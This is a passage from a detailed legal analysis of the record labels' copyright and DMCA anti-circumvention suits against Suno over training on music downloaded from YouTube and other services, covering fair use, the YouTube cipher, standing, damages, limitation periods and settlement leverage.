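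If Judge Saylor treats the downloads as a separate use, Suno will struggle to show that they had a purpose of their own. Alsup found that Anthropic's pirated books replaced purchases "copy for copy", and the labels also sell most of their music. At a dollar a song, the 2,013,545 clips in the "youtube_music" file would have cost Suno about $2 million. But Chhabria considered the same kind of loss and thought a few missed sales to AI developers could not outweigh a highly transformative purpose.

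Paying for the songs might not have solved Suno's problem either. Download stores commonly sell songs for personal use only, so a purchased file might have come with terms that ruled out training. The closest musical equivalent to Anthropic's buying and scanning books would be buying second-hand CDs in bulk, which Suno could have done without asking the labels. Under Alsup's reasoning that might well have been lawful, and the labels would have received nothing from it.

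### Good faith and unlawful access

Judge Saylor could reject the idea of a separate use and still count the source of the music against Suno under the first fair use factor. He could do so if he accepts the labels' argument that a company acting in bad faith cannot claim an equitable defence.

The labels can rely on *Harper & Row v. Nation Enterprises*, a 1985 Supreme Court case. *The Nation* had obtained the unpublished memoirs of former president Gerald Ford and printed excerpts before *Time* could run those it had paid for. The Court ruled against *The Nation*, writing that fair use "presupposes good faith and fair dealing", and thought it relevant that the magazine had knowingly exploited a "purloined manuscript". Suno's lawyers will point out that the labels had published their recordings long before Suno copied them, whereas *The Nation* took away Ford's chance to publish first.

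The Court has since become much more sceptical of this idea. In *Google v. Oracle*, a 2021 case about Google's copying of software code for Android phones, it said it was reasonable to doubt whether bad faith has any role in fair use, since copyright is "not a privilege reserved for the well-behaved". Alsup read the later *Warhol* decision as requiring judges to look at what a company does with a copy rather than at its state of mind, and he left good faith out of his reasoning. Chhabria called the law unsettled but doubted that good faith should matter much, because a copier's morals do not affect whether the new product will replace the old one.

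MBHB's *Copywrong*, a law firm's commentary on *Kadrey*, argues that Alsup seemed to draw a distinction based on bad faith while denying it. The facts give this some support, since Anthropic kept its purchased and pirated books in the same library and meant to use them in the same way, yet only the purchased ones were lawful. But payment could also explain the difference, because Anthropic had paid for a copy of each book it scanned. That reading raises the question of whether Suno was entitled to a permanent copy of each song, and being able to play a song for free on YouTube doesn't obviously entitle it to one.

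*Núñez v. Caribbean International News* (2000) may matter more in Boston than either California ruling, because it comes from the First Circuit, the federal appeals court whose decisions bind Judge Saylor. The court said that acquiring a work unlawfully generally weighs against fair use. But the defendant, a newspaper, had obtained its photographs lawfully, so the court did not have to decide how much weight an unlawful acquisition would carry. The decision also came two decades before *Google v. Oracle*. The labels can still cite it to argue that the source counts, and Suno would have to explain why it no longer holds.

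The U.S. Copyright Office's May 2025 report, *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence*, takes a similar position. The Office says that knowingly using a dataset of "pirated or illegally accessed works" should weigh against fair use but not be decisive. It reasons that copyright owners have a right to control access to their works, even against people who want to make fair use of them. Three law professors, Pamela Samuelson, Christopher Sprigman and Matthew Sag, had warned the Office against making lawful access a fixed requirement, and it did not do so.

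"Illegally accessed" describes the labels' accusation against Suno better than "pirated" does. But if Suno is right that YouTube's cipher doesn't control access, it did not access anything illegally. The Copyright Office's report doesn't bind judges. IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Weighs in on AI and Fair Use* (2025) notes that the Office released it as a pre-publication version one day after the Trump administration fired the Librarian of Congress and one day before the administration reportedly fired the head of the Copyright Office.

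The source of the recordings will probably count somewhat against Suno if the court finds that the downloading was unlawful, and hardly at all if it doesn't. It seems unlikely to decide fair use by itself. Under both California judges' approaches, market evidence matters more than Suno's conduct.

### What Suno said about paywalls

The leak also raises doubt about Suno's 2024 statement that it collected music while "abiding by paywalls, password protections, and the like". The statement appeared in a pleading, which is less serious than sworn testimony, but a judge who decided it was false would be less inclined to believe Suno's claims of good faith. In its September 2026 answer, Suno describes its sources more loosely as "publicly available".

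Music Business Worldwide noted that Deezer and Pond5 charge for access, but people can hear some of their music for free. Deezer has long offered 30-second previews through its public API for developers, and Pond5 lets shoppers listen to tracks before they buy, usually with an audible watermark. These previews were probably also available in 2023 and 2024, but the reporting on the leak doesn't confirm this or show that Suno used them.

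404 Media reported 12,287 hours of audio for Deezer, which could be about 1.47 million 30-second previews or about 217,000 whole songs. We can't tell from the total which Suno had, and the answer makes a large difference to Suno's statement.

| How Suno may have got the Deezer audio | Effect on its statement | What would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Free 30-second previews | The statement holds up | Files of about 30 seconds, and code that requests preview addresses |
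| Whole songs through an ordinary account | Suno did not break through a paywall, but music behind a login is hardly on the open internet | Subscription receipts and saved login details |
| Whole songs, by getting around Deezer's controls | The statement is false | The download code, and full-length files with no account to explain them |
| A dataset that somebody else had compiled | It depends on how that person got the music and what Suno knew | The dataset's documentation and Suno's record of downloading it |

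The last possibility has some support. Jamendo accuses Suno of using an academic dataset of Jamendo's music, so a service's name in the code doesn't always mean that Suno got the music directly from that service.

Thirty-second previews are a much less likely explanation for the Pond5 audio. The 62,117 hours in the code would make almost 7.5 million previews of that length, and Pond5 says it has only 2.5 million music tracks. Unless the dataset contained many duplicates, most of the files must have been longer. They could still have been free samples if Pond5 let shoppers hear whole watermarked tracks. Listening to the files would show whether they had watermarks, and clean audio would suggest that Suno had bought the tracks or bypassed the sales page.

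The answer affects Suno's credibility more than the size of Universal's and Sony's claims, since the two labels probably own little of the logged audio from these two services. If Suno used previews, the labels would also have to drop their allegation that it copied each recording in full, at least for those files. Pond5's composers have more at stake, because proof that Suno took unwatermarked tracks without paying would make their case similar to the piracy in *Bartz*.

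The labels may find YouTube more useful than Deezer for attacking the statement. Nine months after making it, Suno admitted to using download programs that the labels say defeat the cipher protecting YouTube's files. The labels can argue that "the like" in Suno's statement covers such a cipher. Suno can answer that YouTube plays songs without requiring payment or a password.

Suno has the records that would settle the Deezer and Pond5 questions, and the labels may already have seen some of them. The labels' experts fingerprinted every file in the training data, so they could easily have noted how long each one was and whether it carried a watermark. The labels mention no such findings in their complaint, but they drafted most of it before the fingerprinting began. The length of the files would not show how Suno paid for them, if it did. To establish that, the labels would need Suno's download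 scripts, account records and receipts from 2023 and 2024, and testimony from the engineers who wrote the code.

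## Whether downloading from YouTube broke the law on bypassing protections

Suno admits it took audio from YouTube with YT-DLP. To win the circumvention claim, the labels must also show that YouTube's rolling cipher controls access to their recordings, and that Suno got past it in a way the law forbids. American judges let several similar claims go ahead in 2026, but none appears to have decided either point on evidence about how the technology works.

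### Access controls and copy controls

Section 1201, which Congress passed in 1998 as part of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), covers two kinds of technical protection. An *access control* keeps people from reaching a work unless they go through an approved process. A *copy control* lets people reach the work but stops them from copying it. When Sony brought the same claim against Udio, Hellerstein (2026) explained in *Order and Opinion Denying Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* that the law treats the two differently.

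| Type of protection | Bypassing it | Supplying tools to bypass it |
|---|---|---|
| Access control | Illegal under section 1201(a)(1) | Illegal under section 1201(a)(2) |
| Copy control | No ban | Illegal under section 1201(b)(1) |

The labels accuse Suno of using download programs, not of supplying them. So if the cipher is only a copy control, Suno did not break section 1201 by bypassing it. Copying the recordings could still infringe copyright, but Suno could plead fair use. The chipmaker Nvidia, which faces a similar suit, argues that the law omits a ban on bypassing copy controls to protect fair use, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *dmca anti circumvention*.

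Section 1201(a)(1) prohibits bypassing technological measures that control access to a work, but it doesn't cover copying a work that is already accessible. In a gallery, a rule like this would apply to a visitor who picks the lock on a closed room, even if he only looks at the paintings, but not to one who breaks the gallery's rules by taking a photograph in an open room.

The labels' claim depends on two terms that the statute defines. To "circumvent" a measure is to "avoid, bypass, remove, deactivate, or impair" it without the copyright owner's authority, for example by descrambling or decrypting a work. A measure "effectively controls access" if, in its ordinary operation, it "requires the application of information, or a process or a treatment," with the copyright owner's authority, before anyone can reach the work. A measure can therefore "effectively" control access even if it is easy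 to defeat.

### What the rolling cipher protects

The labels say that the public may play media only through YouTube's player, which is the one approved way to reach the file whose address the cipher hides. They argue that a program that fetches the file directly bypasses this protection.

Suno replies that YouTube plays the labels' songs free to anyone with a browser. It told the court that YouTube is "the paradigmatic online platform whose content is accessible without circumventing" any protection. On that view, the cipher would control copying rather than access.

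The wording of the labels' complaint helps Suno somewhat. It describes the cipher as designed to prevent or inhibit downloading, copying or distribution, all of which people do after they have gained access to a work. Suno can also point out that the statute protects access to a "work" and that a song is the same work whether someone streams it or holds it as a file. The labels have to argue that getting the file is a separate kind of access. Film studios won a very similar argument about DVDs, and those cases are the labels' best precedents.

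### Judge Saylor's ruling

On 18 August 2026, Saylor (2026), in *Memorandum and Order on Plaintiffs' First Motion to Amend the Complaint*, allowed the labels to add the claim to the first suit. He had to decide only whether their allegations, if true, plausibly described a violation. Neither the Supreme Court nor the First Circuit has interpreted the ban on bypassing access controls, so he drew on decisions from other parts of the country.

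The DVD cases show that a measure can control access to a work even when many people have access to it. In *Disney v. VidAngel*, the studios had encrypted their discs and given the decryption keys only to licensed makers of players. VidAngel decrypted discs with other software and argued that the encryption wasn't an access control, since VidAngel could have watched the same films on an ordinary player. The Ninth Circuit rejected this argument because permission to watch a disc through a licensed player was not permission to decrypt it some other way.

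A measure doesn't control access, however, if people can easily reach the work without going through it. In *Lexmark v. Static Control*, a printer company argued that a check between its printers and toner cartridges protected the printer's software. But anyone who had bought a printer could read that software straight from its memory, so the Sixth Circuit held that the check didn't control access to it. The Fifth Circuit reached the same result for a USB key meant to protect a database of drilling records, because an ordinary database program could open the database without the key.

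Saylor also took from the earlier cases that using the approved process isn't circumvention, even by someone who has no right to use it. In one of them, *I.M.S. v. Berkshire*, a company got into a rival's website with someone else's password. The court found no circumvention because the company had avoided getting permission but hadn't bypassed the password system.

Applying these rules, he rejected the idea that free viewing settles the matter in Suno's favour. The question is what process YouTube ordinarily uses to play a video, and he thought it reasonable to infer that the player must decode the hidden address to find the file. He wrote that, on Suno's reasoning, DVD encryption would stop being an access control if the studios gave away a licensed player with every disc. He saw no suggestion that anyone could readily reach the recordings except through YouTube's player, so *Lexmark* did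 not help Suno on these allegations.

Labels sell many of the same recordings on unencrypted CDs, and Suno could argue that a CD is another open route to the same work. But accepting that argument would remove protection from almost anything its owner also sells in an unprotected form. *Lexmark* and the cases that follow it were about other ways into the product or database in dispute, so a court would probably ask about other ways into YouTube's files.

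Saylor left open how YouTube's player gets from the page to the media file, which the labels' complaint does not explain, and how YT-DL and YT-DLP work. He wrote that these tools might reach the audio by authorised means, such as an issued key, might bypass the cipher altogether, or might fall in "a gray area in between".

| What the evidence may show | Likely result on the order's reasoning |
|---|---|
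| YouTube's player must decode the cipher to play a song | The cipher controls access |
| People can readily reach the same file without meeting the cipher | The cipher does not control access, and the claim fails |
| YT-DLP used a key that YouTube issues | Suno did not circumvent the cipher |
| YT-DLP avoided or disabled the cipher | Suno circumvented it |
| YT-DLP did something in between | Unclear |

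Suno's best argument probably depends on how the programs work. If YouTube sends whatever a browser needs to every visitor, Suno can say that YT-DLP used a key YouTube had issued, much like the borrowed password in *I.M.S.* The labels will say that YouTube issues any such key only for its own player, as the studios did with theirs, and that VidAngel lost on that ground. The comparison with DVDs is weaker here, because the studios chose by contract which manufacturers got their keys, while anyone can open a YouTube page. Expert testimony about the software may therefore matter more to this claim than legal argument about the statute. According to PayAuthors, the first expert reports are due on 28 January 2027.

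### Other courts on YouTube's protections

Four months before the ruling against Suno, Judge Alvin Hellerstein in New York refused to dismiss Sony's claim against Udio. Udio, like Suno, said that the cipher was a copy control. Sony answered that a measure can control both access and copying, and compared YouTube's protections with DVD encryption. Hellerstein left the question open because Sony's complaint didn't establish how the measures work, and he invited Udio to raise it again once there was evidence. The labels and Suno then sent Judge Saylor competing letters about what Hellerstein's ruling meant. Saylor's order is more useful to both sides because he explained which facts would matter and why.

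The Udio claim is still undecided. Sony has filed a second suit against the company after failing to get permission to expand the first, according to Law360's *Sony Lobs Another Copyright Suit Against AI Music Generator*.

*Yout v. RIAA* is older and may prove more important. Yout runs a website where a user enters the address of a video or song and gets a personal copy. The RIAA had asked Google to remove links to Yout from its search results, which cut into the site's advertising income. In 2020 Yout asked the US District Court for the District of Connecticut to declare that its service didn't break section 1201. According to the court's *Yout LLC v. Recording Industry Association of America, Inc* (2022), the complaint described the content Yout accessed as public, with no paywall, encryption or cipher in the way.

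Yout, a stream ripper, lost in Connecticut in 2022. *Yout and RIAA Clash in Court Over YouTube's Alleged Copyright Barriers* (Van der Sar, 2025) reports that the court found Yout had failed to show that it didn't circumvent YouTube's protections. In one respect, the ruling is better for the labels than those against Suno and Udio. A judge must accept the plaintiff's allegations at this stage, which helped the labels against Suno, but Yout lost even though it was the plaintiff.

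Yout appealed to the Second Circuit, the appeals court for New York and Connecticut, with support from the software-hosting site GitHub and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group. According to Chambers' *DMCA Section 1201 Claims*, Yout and its supporters argued that it doesn't matter whether YouTube offers a download button, and that the lower court had confused access controls with copy controls. They also warned that the lower court's reasoning would threaten many useful programs that work similarly. The RIAA responds that Yout confuses the right to watch a stream with a right to download the file.

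In October 2025 Suno and Udio filed their own brief, formally supporting neither party (*Brief for Amici Curiae Suno, Inc. and Uncharted Labs, Inc*, 2025). They said the Connecticut court had not properly separated measures that control access from those that control copying. Complete Music Update (2025) reports that Yout told the appeals court the two AI companies "have it precisely right".

The Second Circuit heard the case in February 2024. Law360's *Yout LLC v. Recording Industry Association of America, Inc* records that the judges questioned whether YouTube uses technical measures to protect copyrighted material at all. The court appears not to have ruled as of early December 2026. Hellerstein would have to follow its ruling, and told both sides that they could raise it. Saylor would not be bound by it, since Massachusetts is in another circuit, but he would have to take it seriously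 as the only appeals court decision on YouTube's measures. A narrow ruling about the wording of Yout's complaint would be of little use in either case.

The cipher has also come up in *Cordova v. Huneault*, in which one YouTube creator accused another of ripping clips of his videos for reaction videos. In January 2026, Magistrate Judge Virginia DeMarchi in California found that the plaintiff had adequately alleged that measures including "rolling-cipher technology" control access to his videos, according to Copyhype's *Friday's Endnotes* (2026). McCarthy (2026), in *This Week in the “DMCA Eating Copyright Law”*, adds that it made no difference to the judge that the public could watch the videos. He worries that a series of modest decisions on pleadings could let section 1201 displace the ordinary copyright rules for public content.

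The defendant in *Cordova* said he might have recorded his screen instead of using a ripping tool. Recording a video as it plays copies it without interfering with the cipher, so it probably doesn't circumvent anything. Suno can't make this argument because it has already named the tool it used.

Creators have brought many similar claims against companies that train AI on video. Judges have refused to dismiss suits against Snap (MediaPost, *Judge Sides Against Snap In Scraping Battle*, 2026), ByteDance (MediaPost, *ByteDance Must Face Suit Over Scraping*, 2026) and Apple (MediaPost, *Apple Must Face Suit Over YouTube Scraping*, 2026). In the ByteDance case, the judge found it plausible that the company had circumvented at least some of YouTube's protections, according to Law360's *ByteDance Can't Shake YouTubers' AI Video Copyright Suit*. Law360's *Runway AI Must Face Video Scraping DMCA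 Suit, Judge Says* reports that a judge in New York also refused to dismiss a suit against Runway AI, which makes video generators.

ChatGPT Is Eating the World suggests that these suits are appealing partly because creators can bring a circumvention claim without first registering a copyright and still seek statutory damages. The run of rulings makes it unlikely that Suno could have had the claim dismissed early, but it is much weaker evidence that Suno will lose, because each judge had to accept the plaintiff's description of YouTube's technology.

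### What the leaked code adds

The leak supports the labels' claim that Suno downloaded music from YouTube in bulk, which Suno had already admitted. The labels also need to show that YouTube had the cipher in place when Suno took their songs. The leaked code is from 2023 and 2024, so it may help a little with this, but Suno's own download records would give more precise dates.

Suno's use of Bright Data's proxies does not by itself prove circumvention, because a proxy hides who is requesting a file but does nothing to the cipher. It does look more incriminating, and it may well show that Suno wanted to hide the source of its requests.

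Proxies would matter more if the labels relied on a protection other than the cipher. In Ted Entertainment (2026), YouTube creators suing OpenAI argue that YouTube also controls access by blocking internet addresses and limiting how many requests each one can make. They plead these measures separately from the cipher. A company that spreads its requests over thousands of addresses could be trying to get around such limits.

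A New York case about Google's search results gives that approach some support. Reddit sued SerpApi, which sells a scraping tool, and Perplexity, an AI search company that used it. Reddit alleged that they took Reddit posts from Google's results by getting past SearchGuard, a Google system that tries to block automated visitors. Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit Inc. v. SerpApi LLC* (2026) explains that the tool allegedly used proxies, false browser information and behaviour that mimicked a person. The judge let Reddit's circumvention claims against both companies proceed, and found that SearchGuard could control access even though human visitors could read the same posts.

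Reddit had alleged much more than the use of proxies. It identified a system meant to tell people from machines and described how the tool fooled it. The published details about Suno contain nothing comparable, and they don't show that YouTube ever blocked one of Suno's addresses or that Suno switched to proxies in response. Logs of failed requests followed by a purchase from Bright Data would be far better evidence. The labels would also have to add a limit on requests to their case, because the claim that Saylor allowed is about the cipher.

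Even then, Suno could reasonably reply that a limit on requests may be more like a copy control, because it restricts how much one visitor can take without keeping anyone from hearing a particular song. The *Reddit* ruling offers some support to both sides here, because the judge also insisted on separating access controls from copy controls. He dismissed a claim under section 1201(b) because SearchGuard blocks access and doesn't control what people do with content once they have it. Suno could argue that YouTube's cipher does the opposite, since it lets people hear the music but stops them from keeping it.

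The leak does not show that Suno bypassed any protection at Deezer or Pond5. A dataset labeled with Deezer's name, even a large one, does not show which measures protected the files or what Suno did to those measures. Using free previews would not involve circumvention. Under the reasoning in *I.M.S.*, ordinary access through a paid account would not either, even if Suno broke Deezer's terms by using the account to collect training data.

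### Whether fair use can excuse circumvention

If the cipher only controls copying, bypassing it was not a violation, and a court need not decide whether fair use excuses circumvention. Suno's argument that the cipher does not control access could therefore largely take the place of a fair-use defence to circumvention. If the cipher does control access, the labels say that Suno is liable even if its later use of the recordings was fair.

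The statute's text somewhat favours the labels. Section 1201(c) preserves defences "to copyright infringement, including fair use", but circumvention is a separate violation. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley*, a 2001 case about a program for decrypting DVDs, the Second Circuit rejected the argument that this clause lets people circumvent protections to make fair use of a work. Slashdot's *Court Rules That Ripping YouTube Clips Can Violate the DMCA* (2026) reports that the plaintiff's lawyer in *Cordova* takes the same view of ripping from YouTube.

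Suno's best counter-argument is that section 1201 should apply only to circumvention connected with copyright infringement. The Federal Circuit adopted a version of this requirement in 2004 in *Chamberlain v. Skylink*, where a maker of garage-door openers sued under the statute over a rival's remote control. Under that approach, a ruling that both the downloads and the training were fair use could also defeat the circumvention claim. The Ninth Circuit rejected the requirement in 2010. The First Circuit has not taken a side, and the judge in *Reddit* found it unnecessary to choose because the allegations met even the stricter test.

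Suno could also argue that a ban with no room for fair use violates the First Amendment. In 2024 the federal appeals court in Washington rejected a similar constitutional challenge. Techdirt's *Appeals Court Rejects DMCA Constitutional Challenge Because Apparently Fair Use Means Nothing* (2024) strongly criticises the ruling as a limit on free expression. Hudson Institute's *EFF Dealt Another Blow in Attempt to Strike Down Section 1201* defends the law, arguing that a right to make fair use of a copy doesn't include a right to obtain one. Because the challenge was to the law in general, the ruling did not settle how the First Amendment applies to a particular defendant, but it offers Suno little support.

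Every three years the Librarian of Congress can exempt particular uses from the ban on bypassing access controls. The existing exemptions for text and data mining cover academic research, so they don't apply to Suno, a commercial developer. It seems more likely than not that fair use won't protect Suno if the labels prove that it circumvented an access control. But the First Circuit could still require a link between the circumvention and copyright infringement, and then the outcome would depend on whether the downloads were fair use.

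### Whether the labels can sue over YouTube's measure

Suno also pleads in its October answer that the labels lack both Article III and statutory standing to bring this claim, according to PayAuthors. Article III of the US Constitution requires a plaintiff to have suffered a real injury that the defendant caused. Statutory standing depends on whether Congress gave this kind of plaintiff a right to sue. A defendant needn't argue its defences fully in an answer, but the obvious basis for this one is that YouTube, which runs the cipher, isn't suing.

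The statute makes this argument hard to win. Section 1203 lets "any person injured" by a violation sue, not just whoever installed the protection. In *Reddit*, the judge allowed a claim over a system that Google ran, and rejected SerpApi's argument that only copyright owners could bring one. Universal and Sony are in a stronger position than Reddit was, because they say they own the recordings, while Reddit based part of its case on posts its users had written.

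Suno could argue that bypassing the cipher did not injure the labels, since anyone could already hear the songs free. The labels will answer that it let Suno avoid paying for a licence. The *Reddit* judge accepted a similar theory of lost profits, in which Reddit alleged that SerpApi's tool gave Perplexity a way to avoid the deals other AI companies had signed. The labels license their music widely, so they should be able to show that a licensing market existed.

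The labels may have more trouble over authority. By statute, the measure must require a process applied with the copyright owner's authority to gain access to the work, so the labels must connect YouTube's measure with their own permission. Google failed on much the same point in its suit against SerpApi. It ran SearchGuard but did not own the third-party content in its results, and Loeb & Loeb report that the court dismissed the claim because Google hadn't described the terms of its licences. The July 2026 ruling left Google free to try again, according to Techdirt's *dmca 1201*.

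Reddit got further because it described contract terms that restricted the use of its content and required protection against unauthorised access. The judge didn't require Reddit to have approved SearchGuard in particular. The labels can probably do as well if their YouTube licences contain similar terms. They may also need evidence from YouTube, because Suno denies their account of the technology's purpose.

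The labels could have a harder time with unofficial uploads. If a fan posts an a cappella version of a song without permission, Suno can argue that the label never authorised YouTube to control access to that copy. The labels might reply that their licences also cover music in users' videos. The problem would affect only some of the recordings, and the labels could avoid it by relying on songs that Suno took from their official channels.

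## What the claims are worth and who has the stronger hand in settlement

If the labels win, a jury will probably decide how much Suno owes. It can award $750 to $30,000 for each recording Suno infringed, or up to $150,000 if Suno infringed wilfully, and $200 to $2,500 for each act of circumvention.

The labels could instead claim their actual losses and Suno's profits from the infringement, and they can wait until shortly before final judgment to choose. Statutory damages are probably worth far more to them. Boles (2026) reports in *Apple fights Suno deposition demand ahead of December 1 hearing* that Apple has given both sides a spreadsheet of tracks it identified as made with Suno, with play counts. An expert could use it to estimate how much those tracks earned in royalties on Apple Music. But Universal told investors in March that dilution was not a material issue for its revenue, so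 any estimate of lost royalties is likely to be modest.

### What a judgment could cost

| Award per recording | Origin of the figure | First suit (560 recordings) | Second suit (60,202 recordings) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $750 | Statutory minimum | $420,000 | $45 million |
| $3,000 | Roughly the *Bartz* settlement | $1.7 million | $181 million |
| $22,500 | Boston jury, 2009 | $12.6 million | $1.35 billion |
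| $30,000 | Maximum without wilfulness | $16.8 million | $1.81 billion |
| $75,000 | VidAngel jury, 2019 | $42 million | $4.52 billion |
| $150,000 | Maximum for wilful infringement | $84 million | $9.03 billion |

News reports usually lead with the $9.03 billion in the last row. To collect that much, the labels would have to defeat Suno's fair use defence, prove that they own all 60,202 recordings, show that Suno acted wilfully, and persuade a jury to award the maximum for each one. Juries have awarded well below the maximum even when they thought badly of the defendant.

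The Boston jury in the table found that Joel Tenenbaum, a student, had wilfully infringed copyright by sharing 30 songs online. It ordered him to pay $675,000 to a group of record companies that included Sony and Universal. The trial judge ruled the award unconstitutionally large and cut it by 90%, but the First Circuit reversed her and in 2013 upheld the full sum. Another jury ordered VidAngel, the film service from the DVD cases, to pay $75,000 for each of 819 titles, plus $1,250 a title for circumvention. VidAngel was already bankrupt, and a year later the studios settled for $9.9 million, less than a sixth of the jury's award.

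Neither case involved close to 60,000 works. The Constitution bars an award that is "wholly disproportioned to the offense", and a company facing damages larger than its own value would have a much better argument on that point than Tenenbaum did.

The *Bartz* figure is a more realistic guide to a settlement. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion for about 480,000 pirated books, or roughly $3,000 a book, about 2% of the theoretical maximum. But the authors had a stronger bargaining position than the labels do now, because Judge Alsup had already ruled that the pirated library was not fair use and Anthropic faced a class trial over it. The labels have no such ruling. Books also cost more than songs, though judging by the Tenenbaum award, a jury may not care much about the retail price.

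The minimum statutory damages may be a greater threat to Suno than the maximum. Even if a jury found for the labels but thought they had suffered little harm, it would have to award at least $750 per recording, unless Suno proved innocent infringement. The labels say Suno trained on millions of their recordings. For one million recordings, the minimum would total $750 million, if the labels could prove they owned each one and had sued in time.

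Circumvention adds comparatively little. At one act for each recording in the second suit, Suno would owe between $12 million and $151 million. But the statute doesn't define an "act". The leaked count of YouTube Music clips is 2,013,545, and if the labels owned every clip and the court treated each download as an act, the range would be $403 million to $5 billion. The labels certainly don't own every clip, but this count is one of the few numbers from the leak that could be used in a damages calculation.

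### How many recordings would count

In its brief against adding the extra recordings, Suno (2026) insisted that the labels prove ownership of each recording separately. It wants to see the employment agreements or transfers, some of them decades old, through which each label got its rights from the artist. The law helps the labels by treating a registration made within five years of release as evidence that the copyright is valid. Suno says proving ownership is not mere "box-ticking", but the public copy of its brief leaves blank what it found when it checked the first 560 recordings. The labels reduced their own count from 61,026 recordings in May to 60,202 in September, and the public summaries of the filings don't explain why.

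The labels had tried to avoid this work in the summer of 2025. While negotiating over the fingerprinting, they asked Suno to accept that they held valid copyrights, "eligible for statutory damages", in an unspecified number of further recordings. Suno refused. The concession could have cost it $750 or more per recording.

The damages also depend on whether the court counts songs or albums. The statute treats all the parts of a compilation as one work, and the Second Circuit has allowed only one award per album when the owner released the songs that way. If the second suit's recordings averaged ten to an album, counting by album would cut its maximum from $9.03 billion to about $903 million. The First Circuit's test favors the labels more because it considers whether each item has economic value of its own. In 1993 that court allowed a separate award for each episode of a television series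 that the owner sold as a set. People stream and buy songs individually, so Judge Saylor will probably count songs.

To get statutory damages, the labels must also have registered a recording before the infringement began or within three months of its release. For recordings made before 15 February 1972, the owner instead files a list with the Copyright Office and can get statutory damages only for uses that take place more than 90 days after the Office indexes it. This rule covers some of the labels' favourite examples, including "Johnny B. Goode". UMG and Sony say they have filed lists for every pre-1972 recording in the first suit, but their complaint doesn't give the dates. If the Office indexed a recording in 2024, the labels could not get statutory damages for a copy Suno made in 2023.

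### The three-year limit

A copyright owner has three years to sue. The first suit came less than a year after Suno's launch, so it should be within the limit. The second was filed on 18 September 2026, and on the strictest reading of that limit it covers only copying since 18 September 2023. Suno opened its test version in July 2023, so it must have collected some training audio before the cut-off. The published details of the leak date the code only to 2023 and 2024. If the files show that Suno had finished a YouTube dataset by August 2023, they would help Suno more than the labels.

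Suno pleads this defence in its October answer, according to PayAuthors, but it looks weak. In the First Circuit, the limitation period starts when the owner knew or should have known of the infringement. The Supreme Court held in 2024 that an owner whose claim is timely under such a rule can recover for older copying too, though it left open whether the rule itself is right. Suno would have to show that the labels should have discovered the infringement within about two months, when people were still using its program through a channel on the chat service Discord. Suno complains in its own brief that the labels waited nine months to contact it.

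Training also makes new copies, and those Suno made for its 2024 models fall within the three-year limit even if it downloaded the songs much earlier. The labels can't use this argument for the circumvention claims, because any bypassing of the cipher happened during the download. For the oldest downloads, they would need the First Circuit's more generous rule, and they can point out that Suno didn't tell them about YouTube until May 2025.

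### Whether the leak shows wilfulness

An infringer acts wilfully if it knows that it is infringing or recklessly ignores the possibility. For the second suit, wilfulness raises the maximum from $1.81 billion to $9.03 billion. It does not raise the maximum for circumvention.

The labels rely mostly on Suno's secrecy. UMG and Sony quote one co-founder's description of the training material as a "mix of proprietary and public data", and another's assurance that Suno's practices were "fairly in line with what other people are doing". They also accuse Suno of hiding the evidence when users publicise songs that reveal its training data. Suno has a fairly good explanation for some of this. Few AI developers would have agreed to what Suno says the RIAA demanded in a 2024 letter: a complete list of its training material, including music the labels didn't own, and a full account of its revenue, with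 no promise to keep any of it confidential.

The leaked dataset names help the labels somewhat, because they make it implausible that Suno didn't know what it was copying. But, as with the innocence defence, they don't show that Suno thought the copying was unlawful. The proxies help the labels less, because they hid Suno from YouTube rather than from the labels.

The dates in the code could be worth more than either. If Suno was still adding to its "youtube_music" dataset after 24 June 2024, it was collecting songs while the record companies were suing it for doing so. 404 Media's account doesn't give the date of the last update. Even if it was, Suno would say it honestly believed its copying was fair use, and could cite *Bartz* and *Kadrey* as proof that two judges later found similar training lawful. To rebut this, the labels would want internal messages about legal risk. If Suno defends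 its good faith by pointing to its lawyers' advice, it will probably have to hand over that advice as well.

### How one lawsuit became two

Suno called the labels' attempt to add 61,026 recordings a standard tactic in which companies that own music in bulk sue over a sample, then add more when discovery is nearly over. While Judge Saylor was considering the request, Judge Hellerstein in New York refused to let Sony add 30,442 recordings to the 333 in its case against Udio. Suno's lawyers sent that ruling to the Boston court three days later, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Why a fight over 61,000 recordings could shape the future of AI*.

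Judge Saylor came to the same conclusion on 18 August. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *UMG Recordings denied bid to add 61,026 additional works to 1st suit* (2026) describes a parallel lawsuit as the less unappealing of his two options and notes that *Concord v. Anthropic* also split into parallel suits. Suno had told the judge that a separate action was "the proper course", so it could hardly object to the second suit.

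Nine Sony affiliates joined the labels in the new case. According to PayAuthors, the complaint has separate infringement claims for recordings made before and after the 1972 cutoff. The complaint also challenges Suno's v6 model (Campbell, 2026, *Sony Music and UMG say Suno's new models still violates their copyright*).

On 30 October, Suno asked Judge Saylor to pause the second case until he decides summary judgment in the first. It has a good chance of succeeding, because he said in his August order that he could pause a parallel case while he ruled on fair use. Suno argued that the first case may resolve whether the training was fair use, which is hard to reconcile with its June brief. There, it argued that he could not decide fair use for some 60,000 recordings on evidence about 560, because harm to the market for one set does not prove harm to the market for another. If Suno loses the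 first case, it will presumably return to the June argument.

ChatGPT Is Eating the World, which follows the judge's orders in the case, had listed no ruling on the motion by early December. Anthropic made a similar request in March about the publishers' second suit, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Asks Court to Pause Music Publishers' Second Lawsuit* (2026).

The first case has also been delayed. The deadline for summary judgment motions was at one point 14 August 2026. After several extensions it is now 22 June 2027, and both sides requested the latest extension.

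### Who gains from delay

Delay mostly favours Suno. It can keep signing up subscribers and moving them to newer models while the labels wait for any money. A pause would also save Suno the cost of examining who owns 60,202 recordings if it wins on fair use. But the labels are asking for interest on any award, and filing the second suit stopped the three-year limitation period for the recordings in it, so those claims would not expire during a pause.

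The labels could run out of time to sue over the recordings not covered by their existing suits. In their first complaint, on 24 June 2024, they called it "obvious" that Suno had copied their music en masse. Suno could argue that the three-year limitations period for the rest of their catalogues had started by then at the latest. It would then end no later than 24 June 2027, two days after the motions are due. The labels may therefore have to decide whether to file a third suit, over hundreds of thousands of recordings or more, before they know whether training on them was fair use. They could argue that the period started only in January 2026, when they received the matches, or ask Suno to sign an agreement suspending it.

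Time also brings other rulings, in *Concord*, the OpenAI cases and *Yout*, and nobody can say yet which side those will help.

### What each side could lose

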